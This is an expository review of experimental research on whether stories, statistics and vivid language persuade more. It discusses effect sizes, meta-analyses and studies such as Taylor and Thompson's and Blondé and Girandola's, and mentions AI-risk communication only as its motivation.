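# Stories, statistics and vividness in persuasion, and what the evidence means for communicating AI risk

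## Stories, statistics, arguments and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion researchers study how messages change what people think and do, often by having different people read different versions of a message and then answer the same questions. They have often compared a story about one person with statistics about a large number of people. The results only partly support the common assumption that stories persuade better because they are vivid and statistics are dry. The comparison matters to anyone who writes about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, because they have to choose between telling a story, giving numbers and laying out a chain of reasoning about an event that has not happened.

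### One claim, supported three ways

*Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) gives two made-up examples of evidence that drugs wreck the lives of high-school students. One is a story about Joan, who earned straight A's until she started using crack cocaine, and who within a year was in jail for theft and prostitution. The other is a study of 2,000 students in California, in which 90% of the drug users dropped a full grade point and half of the crack users left school. A speaker could also support the claim with an argument that uses neither: crack produces a craving that crowds out other wants, feeding the craving costs more than a teenager can earn, and so a teenager who is hooked will sooner or later steal or stop coming to class.

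Joan's case is narrative evidence, which supports a claim by describing what happened to particular people. It is also anecdotal because it is a single reported case. The California figures are statistical evidence, which consists of counts, rates or averages over many cases. The reasoning about craving and money is an argument, a set of reasons offered for a conclusion. Arguments can contain cases and statistics, so the categories overlap, and many real messages use all three.

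Narratives also vary in length. Joan's story is two sentences long. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) use "narrative" only for a coherent story that has a beginning, a middle and an end, characters, and a conflict that reaches some resolution. Their material ranges from short videos to films like *The Hunger Games*. A result about feature films is weak evidence about anecdotes as short as Joan's.

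A message is vivid when it is concrete, easy to picture, emotionally interesting, or close to the audience in time, place or the senses. Researchers call the opposite "pallid". Stories, statistics and arguments can each be vivid or pallid. *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) presents one argument against alcohol in both styles. The pallid version says that alcohol slows a person's reactions and makes an accident more likely, while the vivid version says the slowed reactions could lead to "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Neither version includes a character or a number. A statistic can also be vivid (half the crack users gone, every second desk empty by spring), and a story can be dull (a student's grades declined after drug use and a court later convicted her).

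In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994), Baesler and Burgoon separated vividness from the type of evidence by writing four messages: a vivid story, a pallid story, a vivid statistic and a pallid statistic. Many experimenters have not done this, because it is hard to do naturally. A natural-sounding story is usually more concrete, more emotional and easier to follow than a natural-sounding statistic, and it contains details that the statistic has no room for. If the experimenter removes these differences, the story no longer sounds like a story. If they remain and the story is more persuasive, nobody can tell whether the story form, the emotion or the extra detail made it so.

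Even carefully matched stories and statistics can differ in other ways. In Baesler's *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence* (1997), 100 students read either stories or statistics on crime, internships and birth control, and rated the two kinds of message as equally vivid. But they rated the stories as more personal, at about 7 on a nine-point scale against 5 to 6 for the statistics, and on two of the three topics they rated the statistics as more scientific.

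### What the experimenters measure

"Persuaded" can mean several things. These are the outcomes that matter most here, each with an example of an item an experimenter might give people who had just read about Joan.

| Outcome | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person thinks is true | "Most students who use crack drop out of school." (1 = strongly disagree, 9 = strongly agree) |
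| Attitude | How favourably a person judges something | "Trying crack once would be…" (1 = very bad, 9 = very good) |
| Intention | What a person plans to do | "If a friend offered me drugs this year, I would refuse." (1 = very unlikely, 9 = very likely) |
| Behaviour | What a person does | "On how many of the last 30 days did you use an illegal drug?" (asked some months later) |
| Risk perception | How likely or serious a person judges a harm to be, sometimes mixed with worry | "If you tried crack, how likely is it that you would become addicted?" (0–100%) |

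Published labels do not always match the definitions above. The five-item attitude scale that Allen and colleagues used includes "I believe the message conclusion" and "I think the writer is wrong", which measure belief under those definitions. Risk perception is also hard to classify, because it can cover both judgments of likelihood, which are a kind of belief, and worry, which is not. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, treat it as a separate outcome, alongside attitude and behavioural intention.

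Some researchers doubt that it matters much whether a study measures belief, attitude, intention or behaviour. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, treat the four as interchangeable when they compare messages, because earlier work by O'Keefe had found the same average differences between messages whichever outcome the experimenters measured. If that is right, any rule that statistics work better for changing beliefs and stories for changing intentions is doubtful.

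### From answers to effect sizes

Researchers randomly assign people to read about Joan or to read the California figures, so the two groups start out with similar opinions and experience, apart from chance differences. If their average answers then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the messages are the likely cause.

Different experimenters use different scales, so they convert the gap between groups into an effect size. One such measure, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which captures how widely individual answers spread. If Joan's readers average 6.4 on a nine-point scale, the other group averages 6.0 and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.2. The other common measure is r, the correlation between which message people read and how they answered. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation, and its square is the share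 of the variation in answers that goes with the message. For two groups of equal size the conversion is:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

In research comparing stories with statistics, two average values of r are .101 and .016. For r = .101, the formula gives 0.202 / √0.990, so d is about 0.20. For r = .016, it gives 0.032 divided by almost exactly 1, so d is about 0.03.

Few people have an intuition for these units. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes a measure that is easier to understand, the probability that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is 50% when there is no effect, about 51% when d is 0.03, and about 56% when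 d is 0.20.

A d of 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that a d of 0.1 would matter a lot if it were a reliable fall in suicides. A better benchmark is the effect of other choices about a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices, such as using humour or stressing gains over losses, across 1,149 studies, and the median of their average effects was an r of about .10. An r of .101 is therefore small but typical for this field.

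### Averages, and the spread around them

One experiment on a hundred students gives a rough answer, so researchers combine the experiments on a question in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to the same measure of effect size and average them, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. They report the average with a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average itself.

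That interval is easy to misread as the range of results one might get. True effects differ from study to study, because the topics, the audiences and the messages differ, and this variation beyond sampling error is called heterogeneity. The prediction interval takes it into account by giving the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, compute it as:

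average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are a few dozen studies. Without τ², the formula gives the confidence interval. Running more studies shrinks SE but not τ, so the prediction interval can be very wide even when the average is very precise. Many papers instead report I², the percentage of the observed variation that comes from true differences rather than sampling error. I² can be high whether the effects are all large and positive or point in both directions, so it doesn't show the range of effects as a prediction interval does.

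O'Keefe and Hoeken report an average r of .067 in favour of narratives over non-narrative messages, based on 34 comparisons. The confidence interval ran from .028 to .105, and the prediction interval from −.107 to .237. Stories probably have a small advantage on average, but the plain version of a campaigner's new message could still work better. Across the message choices O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values.

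Accounting for moderators, conditions that make an effect larger, smaller or reversed, did little to help. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked within one such condition at a time, 90 of 93 intervals still included zero.

Publication bias can also distort a meta-analysis. Studies with clear positive results are more likely to be published than studies without them, which inflates the average effect. A common check compares small studies with large ones. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if they report systematically larger effects than big studies do, some small studies with disappointing results are probably missing. Rahmani and colleagues ran this check on 377 findings and found essentially no relation between the size of a study and the size of its effect. That is reassuring, though the check looks for only one pattern. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that even their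 small averages may be too high.

### Compared with what?

If people who read Joan's story end up more hostile to drugs than people who read nothing, then the story works better than no message. We can't conclude that it works better than the California figures, because nobody in that experiment saw them. The story form may not have helped either, since a plain paragraph saying that crack can take a good student to jail within a year might have worked just as well.

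The best-known figures on the persuasive power of stories are of this limited kind. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled studies of exposure to narratives. Exposure moved people's beliefs (r = .17, from 37 effect sizes and 7,376 people), attitudes (r = .19, from 40 and 7,132) and intentions (r = .17, from 28 and 5,211) towards the story's position. For behaviour r was .23, but from only five effect sizes. An r of .17 means that someone who met the story scores higher than someone who did not about 60% of the time. The medium made no difference to the size of the effect, and results were mixed on whether fiction and fact differed. The analysis suggested that other factors also influenced the effect, but Braddock and Dillard could not identify them.

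O'Keefe and Hoeken left this meta-analysis out of their own review because its comparison groups had received either no message or an irrelevant one. Such studies, they wrote, test whether a narrative is more persuasive than "staying silent on the subject". Someone who has already decided to speak needs to know how the story compares with the other things they could say. The figure of .067, which corresponds to about 54%, is the relevant one for that choice. It comes from the health messages that Shen and colleagues collected in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*. Braddock and Dillard drew on a different set of studies, so the drop from .17 to .067 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of plain text. It is roughly what one would expect, though, if much of a story's effect came from its content rather than its form.

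Rahmani and colleagues made both comparisons for film, television and radio, using experiments published from 2009 to 2020. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, narratives had an average effect of 0.236 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.139 to 0.332). Compared with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information, the average was 0.231 (−0.133 to 0.595). The second average comes from only 14 comparisons, against 63 for the first, and its interval is consistent with a large advantage for narratives, no advantage or a modest disadvantage. The similar averages therefore don't show that the informational versions had no effect.

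Comparing a story with a statistic is a different test again, because the two messages differ in content as well as form. Joan's story reports her jail sentence, while the California figures show a fall in grades across hundreds of students. Allen and colleagues added a baseline message of about the same length that made the claim with neither kind of evidence. This lets researchers check whether the story or the statistic persuades people more than the claim alone.

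In all of these comparisons, participants read or watch what the experimenter gives them, but people outside the laboratory can turn the page or change the channel. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of narrative entertainment may be that it attracts people who would never sit through a lecture, and participants in several of their studies did enjoy the narrative version more. But none of the experiments comparing the two formats let people choose whether to watch.

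## The claim that vivid information persuades more, and the tests it failed

In their 1980 book *Human Inference*, the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross turned the everyday belief in vividness into a scientific claim. They wrote that people's inferences and behaviour are "more influenced by vivid, concrete information than by pallid and abstract propositions", and they meant this as a criticism of human reasoning. For example, someone who hears that smoking shortens lives may answer that he knows a man who smoked three packs a day and lived to be ninety-nine, a response Nisbett and Ross called the "man-who" syndrome. Similarly, a car buyer who has read a magazine's repair figures for hundreds of Volvos may decide against buying one because a friend's Volvo keeps breaking down. The friend's car adds one case to the hundreds, so it should barely affect the decision. If it changes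 the buyer's mind, the buyer is probably responding to something other than its value as evidence, and Nisbett and Ross thought that this was often its vividness.

They defined vivid information by the properties already described, such as concreteness and closeness to the audience, and added that these make it "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, note that researchers use this definition widely. This definition makes the claim hard to test. It combines several properties, so an experimenter who adds a photograph and one who replaces an abstract word with a concrete one are both studying "vividness", though the two changes may work differently. It also includes the effect on the audience, so if a colourful message fails to hold attention, a defender of the claim can reply that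 it wasn't vivid.

Nisbett and Ross proposed several mechanisms, which Smith and Shaffer summarise. People may pay more attention to a vivid message, think it through and connect it with other things they know, and go over it again later. All of this would make the message easier to recall when they make a judgment. Ease of recall matters because people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A buyer who can still picture the friend's Volvo on a tow truck will overestimate how often Volvos break down.

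Each step in this chain could fail even if the earlier ones worked. People who think harder about a bad argument may notice that it is bad, and people may remember a message well and still disagree with it. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which photographs made a message's arguments easier to recall and also shifted people's judgments. But when the experimenters modelled the causes statistically, the improved recall did not account for the shift, so the photographs apparently affected judgments in some other way.

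Pham, Meyvis and Zhou (2000), in *Beyond the Obvious*, compared people who differ in how clearly they form mental pictures. If vivid information persuades by creating mental pictures, the people who form the clearest ones should respond to it most. In one study, 83 students in Belgium imagined that they had won a holiday in a lottery and could swap it for another winner's cruise. They read a short, plain description of their own prize and a longer description of the cruise, with a testimonial from a friend who had been on it. Across four studies of different decisions, people with vivid imagery often gave the vivid information less weight than other people did, and gave more weight to less obvious information. These results count against the simplest version of the imagery explanation, but they don't show whether vivid information persuades more on average.

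### Choosing a course

Later writers most readily cite an experiment in Borgida and Nisbett's *The Differential Impact of Abstract Versus Concrete Information on Decisions* (1977) as evidence for the vividness effect. Undergraduates were deciding which courses to take. Some saw the average ratings that large numbers of earlier students had given each course. Others heard a handful of students comment briefly on the courses, face to face. The comments substantially affected their choices, while the averages had little effect.

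Statistically, this looks like the Volvo mistake, because hundreds of ratings are a better guide to what students think of a course than the opinions of three or four people in the room. Pham and colleagues still cited the experiment in 2000 as evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight.

But the two groups of students differed in much more than the vividness of their information. One group heard live speakers, while the other got numbers. Listeners could judge whether a speaker seemed sensible or similar to them, and may have felt some pressure to follow a recommendation made in person. The comments could also include reasons. A student who hears that a course is hard work but clearly organised learns something that an average of 4.2 out of 5 can't convey, and can compare it with what she wants from a course. It isn't obviously irrational for her to use that information.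 A handful of recommendations is also easier to act on than a column of averages, which may differ by only a few tenths of a point.

To isolate vividness, an experimenter would have to test these differences separately. Students could read the same comments on paper, or a live speaker could read out the averages with some enthusiasm. If the written comments worked as well as the spoken ones, the reasons in them would be a better explanation than the vividness of the encounter. Borgida and Nisbett's result shows that a few personal recommendations can influence students more than a large survey, but it is weak evidence about why.

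### What Taylor and Thompson found

In their 1982 paper *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments. The experimenters had tried to make information vivid with concrete or colourful language, pictures, video, direct experience and case histories.

Language gives the cleanest comparison, since an experimenter can put the same arguments in colourful or plain words and change little else. Pictures can add information as well as vividness. A photograph of a damaged lung makes an article on smoking more vivid, but it also shows readers what smoking does. Video adds more differences, because viewers see and hear a speaker they may like or dislike, and they can't slow down or go back over a difficult point as readers can. Smith and Shaffer single out the comparison of audiovisual with printed messages as a questionable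 way to manipulate vividness. Direct experience is the hardest to match with a pallid equivalent, because someone who has used a product for an afternoon knows things about it that someone who has read a description doesn't.

Taylor and Thompson found no consistent advantage for the vivid versions. A strong effect of vividness should have appeared repeatedly even in such messy experiments, and the extra information in pictures and direct experience should often have added to it. They concluded that the effect, as studied up to then, was "weak if existent at all". According to Blondé and Girandola, Taylor and Thompson attributed the mixed results mainly to the imprecise and very varied ways in which experimenters had tried to produce vividness. Their verdict was therefore partly about the quality of the research, and they left open the possibility that better experiments would find an effect.

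Case histories looked like an exception. In these experiments, people get a single case, statistics, or both, and the case often has more influence than it deserves. Freling (2014), writing about anecdotes and statistics in decision making, cites Taylor and Thompson for this point, along with other work such as Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's experiments on single cases. A reader could easily think that Taylor and Thompson both denied and confirmed the vividness effect in the same review.

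The two findings are compatible, because Taylor and Thompson did not think that vividness explained the influence of case histories. A case can persuade more than a statistic because the case is strong or because the statistic is weak. People often make poor use of base rates, the figures for how common something is in a population, and may do so even when the competing case is dull. An experiment needs a pallid story as well as a vivid one, as Baesler and Burgoon's had, to separate the effect of vividness from the effect of using a case. If a flat sentence saying that the friend's Volvo needed four repairs in a year moves buyers as much as a colourful account does, and both move them more than the magazine's figures, then the advantage comes from using a case, not from vivid details such as the tow truck.

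These two results have different practical implications for writers. If stories persuade because they are vivid, writers should add vivid detail. But if the problem is that readers don't know what to do with a percentage, vivid detail doesn't address it, and explaining the percentage might help just as much as telling a story.

### The illusion account

Most people find it hard to believe that vivid messages don't persuade better. Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson offered an explanation in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?* (1988). In two experiments, they measured people's attitudes and also asked people to rate how persuasive the messages were. As Blondé and Girandola summarise the results, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than pallid ones, but the vivid messages did not change attitudes any more than the pallid ones did. On this account, the vividness effect exists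 mainly in people's mistaken beliefs about what persuades them.

Such a mistake would be understandable. Smith and Shaffer cite the same work by Collins and her colleagues as evidence that people remember vivid information better. A woman who hears a colourful speech notices that it held her attention, and a week later she still remembers its best image. She can't tell how a duller speech with the same arguments would have affected her opinions, because she never heard it. She has only her interest and memory to go on, so she reasonably but perhaps wrongly takes them as signs that the speech was persuasive.

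The speaker gets the same kind of feedback, because people come up afterwards and mention the image, not the averages. Even a careful campaign can make the mistake if it shows volunteers two drafts of a leaflet and asks which is more convincing. The volunteers will pick the vivid draft whether or not it changes more minds, and the campaign will print it. To find out which draft persuades more, the campaign would have to give the drafts to separate groups and compare their attitudes afterwards. Few people who write speeches or leaflets do this, so they have little chance to learn from experience that they are wrong.

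The belief has survived. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, described it as common among marketing practitioners, although experiments had variously found that vividness increased persuasion, reduced it or made no difference. *Professional Speechwriting*, a public-speaking textbook, still teaches it. The book gives the example of an experiment in which investors responded more strongly to a report that sales "jumped" and that analysts found this "very impressive" than to a report that sales "increased" and that analysts saw this as "positive". But "very impressive" is also higher praise than "positive", so an investor who took the analysts seriously would have a good reason to prefer the first company, regardless of how vivid the wording was.

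The illusion account also has a weakness, because it depends on a null result. A rating is an immediate reaction to a message, whereas an attitude to smoking or private schooling comes from years of experience, and one message can't be expected to change it much. Vividness could therefore have a small but real effect on attitudes and a much larger one on ratings. Suppose the true effects were d = 0.15 for attitudes and d = 0.6 for ratings, in an experiment with 30 people in each group. The experimenter would have roughly a 63% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in ratings, but only about a 9% chance of finding one in attitudes. The most likely outcome would be a significant difference in ratings alone, which would look just like an illusion. The ratings would still exaggerate the effect of vividness, but people would be right that it makes messages more persuasive.

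### How much the failures can show

The same problem affects the wider literature. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments without pooling their effect sizes in a meta-analysis, which makes a small effect easy to miss. If vividness really increased agreement by d = 0.2, an experiment that gave 30 people the vivid message and 30 the pallid one would have about a 12% chance of a significant result. On average, about nine in ten such experiments would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people for each message. Even much later experiments have fallen far short of that. Smith and Shaffer's first experiment, for example, had 45 participants for three messages.

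If vividness had a large general effect, say d = 0.8, an experiment with 30 people per group would detect it about 86% of the time, and a reviewer in 1982 would have found clear positive results in the great majority of studies. The failures are therefore good evidence against a large advantage that holds across topics and methods, but weak evidence against a small one. When Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, they found a positive average effect of d = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions.

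Other defenders of vividness blamed the experimenters' messages. Sherer and Rogers argued in 1984 that the vivid ones had not been vivid enough, and Smith and Shaffer add that most experimenters never asked participants how vivid the messages seemed. When researchers did ask, the differences were sometimes modest. Smith and Shaffer's own readers rated the two vivid messages at about 8 on a nine-point scale and the supposedly pallid one at 6.4. Pham and colleagues asked 44 people which of the two holiday descriptions had attracted more of their attention. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant equal attention, the average was 4.64, although one description included a whole testimonial and the other was a brief summary.

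This defence is hard to refute, as Smith and Shaffer concede, because a critic can say of any null result that a more vivid message would have worked. But it doesn't explain why several experimenters have found vivid messages significantly less persuasive than pallid ones, since a weak manipulation should produce differences close to zero.

Taylor and Thompson had suggested a different reason for the failures. Participants in a laboratory get one message, have nothing else to look at and know they are supposed to pay attention, whereas someone reading a newspaper on a train can skip any article that looks dull. If vividness helps mainly by attracting attention, an experiment that guarantees attention removes its advantage. This explanation has some force, since a message can't persuade people who don't read it. But *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (Frey and Eagly,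 1993) tested it by presenting messages as if by accident and found that the vivid ones persuaded less.

Vividness may also have real effects that cancel out. Kisielius and Sternthal argued in 1984 that the effect of a vivid message depends on how favourable the information it brings to mind is, and in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) they used this idea to explain why experiments so often find no effect. For example, a photograph of a cruise ship may remind some readers of sunbathing by the pool, which makes them like the cruise more, and remind others of being seasick, which makes them like it less. If these effects balance, the average attitude stays the same and the experimenter reports that the photograph made no difference.

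## When vivid information does persuade

Vivid detail may make some messages more persuasive and others less. Researchers have proposed that its effect depends on how well people remember the message, what the detail makes them think of, how closely they pay attention, and whether the detail supports the main point.

### Memory and delay

Nisbett and Ross expected vividness to work partly through memory. If they were right, vividness should matter little straight after a message, when people still remember all of it, and more once they have forgotten the duller parts. Someone who hears eight arguments for a defendant and eight against, with only one side's arguments made vivid, can weigh all sixteen that afternoon. By the weekend she may remember five of the vivid arguments and two of the plain ones, and her verdict may have moved towards the vivid side.

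Reyes, Thompson and Bower found in *Judgmental biases resulting from differing availabilities of arguments* (1980) that vividness did not affect people's judgments immediately but did after a delay, according to Blondé and Girandola's summary. Sherer and Rogers's 1984 experiment on problem drinking seems to fit this pattern. *Concrete writing style moves readers to act*, a Wylie Communications article for professional writers, reports that the vivid information became more influential over time while the bland information became less so.

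But Shedler and Manis, in *Can the Availability Heuristic Explain Vividness Effects?* (1986), found an immediate effect. Their participants played jurors deciding whether a Mrs Johnson was fit to care for her seven-year-old son, and all of them heard eight arguments in her favour and eight against. For half of the jurors, the favourable arguments included vivid details, such as that the boy used a Star Wars toothbrush "that looks like Darth Vader". For the other half, the unfavourable arguments included the vivid details, such as that a school nurse who had to clean the boy's scraped arm spilled mercurochrome and stained her uniform red. According to Wylie Communications, jurors who heard the vivid favourable arguments rated Mrs Johnson's fitness at 5.8 out of 10, while those who heard the vivid unfavourable ones rated it at 4.3.

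The article wrongly reports this as the first group being "15% more likely" to find her suitable. We can't work out from a 1.5-point gap between average ratings how many jurors would have let her keep her son. The gap also overstates what one side gains by being vivid, because one group heard vivid details in her favor and the other heard vivid details against her. If the details helped and hurt her equally, making one side vivid moved the rating by about 0.75 points compared with an all-plain version. The details may also have been slightly relevant, since a mother who buys a Star Wars toothbrush has probably noticed what her son likes.

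Shedler and Manis also found, using the statistical model described earlier, that better recall did not account for the change in judgment. Myers (2009), in *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*, adds that other experimenters who gave people both sides of a case did not find an immediate effect like Shedler and Manis's. So some evidence suggests that vividness matters more after a delay, but it's doubtful that memory is the reason.

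Blondé and Girandola used meta-regression, which tests whether experiments that differ in some feature also differ in the size of their effects. For each additional item that an experiment's participants recalled, the effect of vividness was larger by 0.22 on attitude (from eight experiments) and by 0.34 on intention (from four). These results look more favourable to memory, but they are based on how much participants recalled, not how much more the readers of the vivid version recalled. People recall more items from a long message than from a short one, whether or not it is vivid.

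One entry also combines figures from two different experiments. The recall figure for Smith and Shaffer's paper, 4.94, is the average across the three groups in their first experiment, who read about smoking, alcohol and weight. The effect size comes from their second experiment, in which different students read about airline terrorism. With only eight experiments in the regression, this error could affect the result.

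### What the detail brings to mind

Kisielius and Sternthal's "availability-valence hypothesis" is that a vivid message helps or hurts depending on how favourable the information it brings to mind is. As Myers explains it, a vivid message makes people think more, so they connect it with more of their own memories. They can keep only a few things in mind at once, so some of their own thoughts displace what the message told them. These thoughts are usually less favourable than what they replace, because an advertiser has already put the best available case into the advertisement.

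This hypothesis predicts that vividness helps when it keeps people thinking about the message's own points and hurts when it leads them into thoughts of their own. In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, Kisielius and Sternthal reported support for this prediction from a series of experiments, some of which compared verbal with pictorial information. Blondé and Girandola calculate effects on attitude of −0.28, −0.46 and +0.16 from three of these experiments, which had 90, 58 and 58 participants. The signs vary, as the hypothesis allows, but none of the effects is reliably different from zero.

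Myers points out a more serious problem, which is that nobody working on this hypothesis directly measured whether people's thoughts were favourable. Without that measurement, the hypothesis can fit any result, because researchers can infer favourable thoughts if the vivid message did better and unfavourable ones if it did worse. To test it properly, an experimenter would have to use people's thoughts to predict which vivid messages would fail before looking at their attitudes.

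Keller and Block's *Vividness Effects: A Resource-Matching Perspective* (1997) makes a more specific prediction, that vivid messages are less persuasive when people think too little or too much about them. People who put in too little effort don't understand the message, and people who put in too much drift into their own associations. Keller and Block found the predicted inverted U, with persuasion highest when people's effort matched what the message required. Averaging over all levels of effort could easily make this pattern look like no effect, and the three average effects that Blondé and Girandola took from the paper are −0.08, −0.17 and −0.08.

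Blondé and Girandola found some support for the role of favourable thoughts. In six experiments, the effect on attitude was 0.72 larger for each additional positive thought participants wrote down. The total number of thoughts made no difference, which suggests that thinking more is not enough by itself. But people who already like a message will write nicer things about it, so the positive thoughts may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. Positive thoughts were also unrelated to the effect on intention.

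Blondé and Girandola also found that vividness had an effect on attitude 0.41 larger for positive topics, such as selling a product, than for negative ones, such as detecting HIV, which matters to anyone writing a warning. But in their table of studies, all eleven experiments with a positive topic were commercial and none of the fifteen with a negative topic was, so the gap could come from any difference between advertisements and the other messages, most of which were about health. They left eight more commercial experiments out of the comparison because they could not tell whether the topics were positive or negative. The simple average effect is about 0.01 in those eight, 0.66 in the eleven positive experiments and 0.23 in the fifteen negative ones. The apparent advantage of positive topics therefore depends heavily on which advertisements they classified as positive.

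### Half-listening

Taylor and Thompson had suggested that vividness helps when messages compete for attention, and Frey and Eagly set out to show this. They recorded vivid and pallid versions of messages about private schooling and about whether airlines should publicise terrorist threats. Some participants knew they were supposed to listen carefully. Others heard a recording seemingly by chance and could attend to whatever they liked.

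Vividness made no difference to memory or persuasion among the careful listeners, but it made the message less memorable and less persuasive for the others. According to Smith and Shaffer, Frey and Eagly had expected the opposite, and they got the same result in a second experiment. Blondé and Girandola put the effect on attitude at d = −0.46, based on 171 people. With an effect of that size, a random listener to the vivid version would be more favourable than a random listener to the pallid one only about 37% of the time.

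Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors had interfered with the message's essential meaning. Someone half-listening to the radio while cooking may catch a striking metaphor but miss the point it was meant to illustrate, so the vivid version can attract attention without persuading.

Other experimenters also failed to find the advantage that Taylor and Thompson had proposed. Myers describes several 1983 studies by Taylor and Wood in which people heard vivid or plain radio messages with full or divided attention. None of them supported the idea. Shedler and Manis used a similar method and found no support either.

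### Fit with the main point

Smith and Shaffer thought that Frey and Eagly had used the wrong images. The terrorism message argued that airlines should not publicise threats, partly because publicity would give the terrorists what they wanted. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". This phrase works against the message's conclusion, because a martyr is willing to die, and a reader who pictures one on her flight will want to be warned.

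They tested this idea first with health messages. Their "congruent" vivid version contained images that supported the argument, such as the bone-crushing accident quoted earlier. The images in the "incongruent" version were equally vivid but irrelevant to the argument, such as alcohol slowing a driver's reactions "to a snail's pace". Readers of the congruent version recalled 6.46 arguments on average, compared with 4.18 for the incongruent version and 4.17 for the pallid one. This experiment had only about 15 people per version and measured recall, not persuasion.

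In the second experiment, 288 students read about airline terrorism, and half got deliberately weak arguments, such as that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. Varying the strength of arguments is a standard way to check how carefully people read, because careful readers find strong arguments more convincing and weak ones less so. The incongruent version closely followed Frey and Eagly's text. The congruent version used images that made threats look silly, including "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls. The table gives the students' average attitudes on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement with the message.

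| Arguments | Pallid | Vivid, incongruent | Vivid, congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Strong | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Gap | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The gap was reliably larger for the version with congruent images than for the one with incongruent images. In the whole sample, neither vivid version differed reliably from the pallid one, but both did among students who said they did not much enjoy thinking. Smith and Shaffer argue that vividness can push these people in particular towards or away from careful reading. However, the difference between these students' responses and those of the other students was not statistically significant.

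Two details of the study don't fit the theory well. If congruent images made people read more carefully, the weak arguments should have become less convincing, but agreement was slightly higher with the images than with the pallid version (3.90 against 3.67). The image of the prank caller may also have added an argument, because it suggests that most threats are hoaxes. A reader persuaded by that suggestion is responding to an additional reason, vividly presented.

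Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin drew a similar distinction in *Figural vividness and persuasion* (2011), between "figural" vividness in the main point and "ground" vividness in the surrounding material. Figural vividness should help persuasion, and ground vividness should distract people from the main point. Blondé and Girandola calculate an effect on attitude of 0.24 from this paper, with a standard error of 0.22, so the result is in the expected direction but very uncertain. The Darth Vader toothbrush doesn't fit this account well, because it is a peripheral detail and details of that kind seem to have helped Mrs Johnson.

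Blondé and Girandola compared congruent with incongruent vividness across 31 experiments and found almost no difference in the effect on attitude (0.09). But the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.39, so the true difference could be larger than the average effect of vividness itself. They also left out the most relevant evidence, because when an experiment had more than two versions, they compared only the most vivid with the least vivid. The value they entered for Smith and Shaffer, 0.30, matches the difference between the congruent version and the pallid one, so their analysis did not include the incongruent version. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that fit matters, and a writer loses little by following Smith and Shaffer's practical advice to find out what images a draft brings to readers' minds before using it.

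### The average across 43 experiments

The 43 experiments that Blondé and Girandola analyzed had 7,575 participants. Vividness had an average effect of 0.31 on attitude across 37 experiments (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and 0.39 on intention across 23 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.56). An effect of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version scores higher than a randomly chosen reader of the pallid version about 59% of the time.

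These averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola found 57 eligible articles but excluded 30 because they could not get the full text or the article lacked the data they needed. They also left out non-significant results reported without means and standard deviations. Researchers who find no significant difference are especially likely to omit these figures, so this rule removes small effects more often than large ones.

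There are also signs of publication bias. In Blondé and Girandola's funnel plots, which show each experiment's effect against its precision, the imprecise experiments fell mostly on one side of the average. A test for this lopsidedness gave p = .07 for attitude and p = .09 for intention, so they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion is too confident, because the test often misses bias when there are only a few dozen studies. Eight of the attitude experiments had fewer than 55 participants, and their effects average about 0.9 if each counts equally. The four largest, with 220 to 445 participants, had effects between 0.26 and 0.37. The small experiments' effects look inflated, but the large experiments still give reason to think that vividness helps on average.

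Blondé and Girandola repeated the analysis without certain groups of experiments.

| Experiments included | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without negative effects | 0.43 | 0.46 |

They took these results to show that their findings were "strongly reliable". Both effects stay positive, but removing the outliers cuts each by almost half. The last row doesn't test robustness, because dropping negative results raises any average that includes them.

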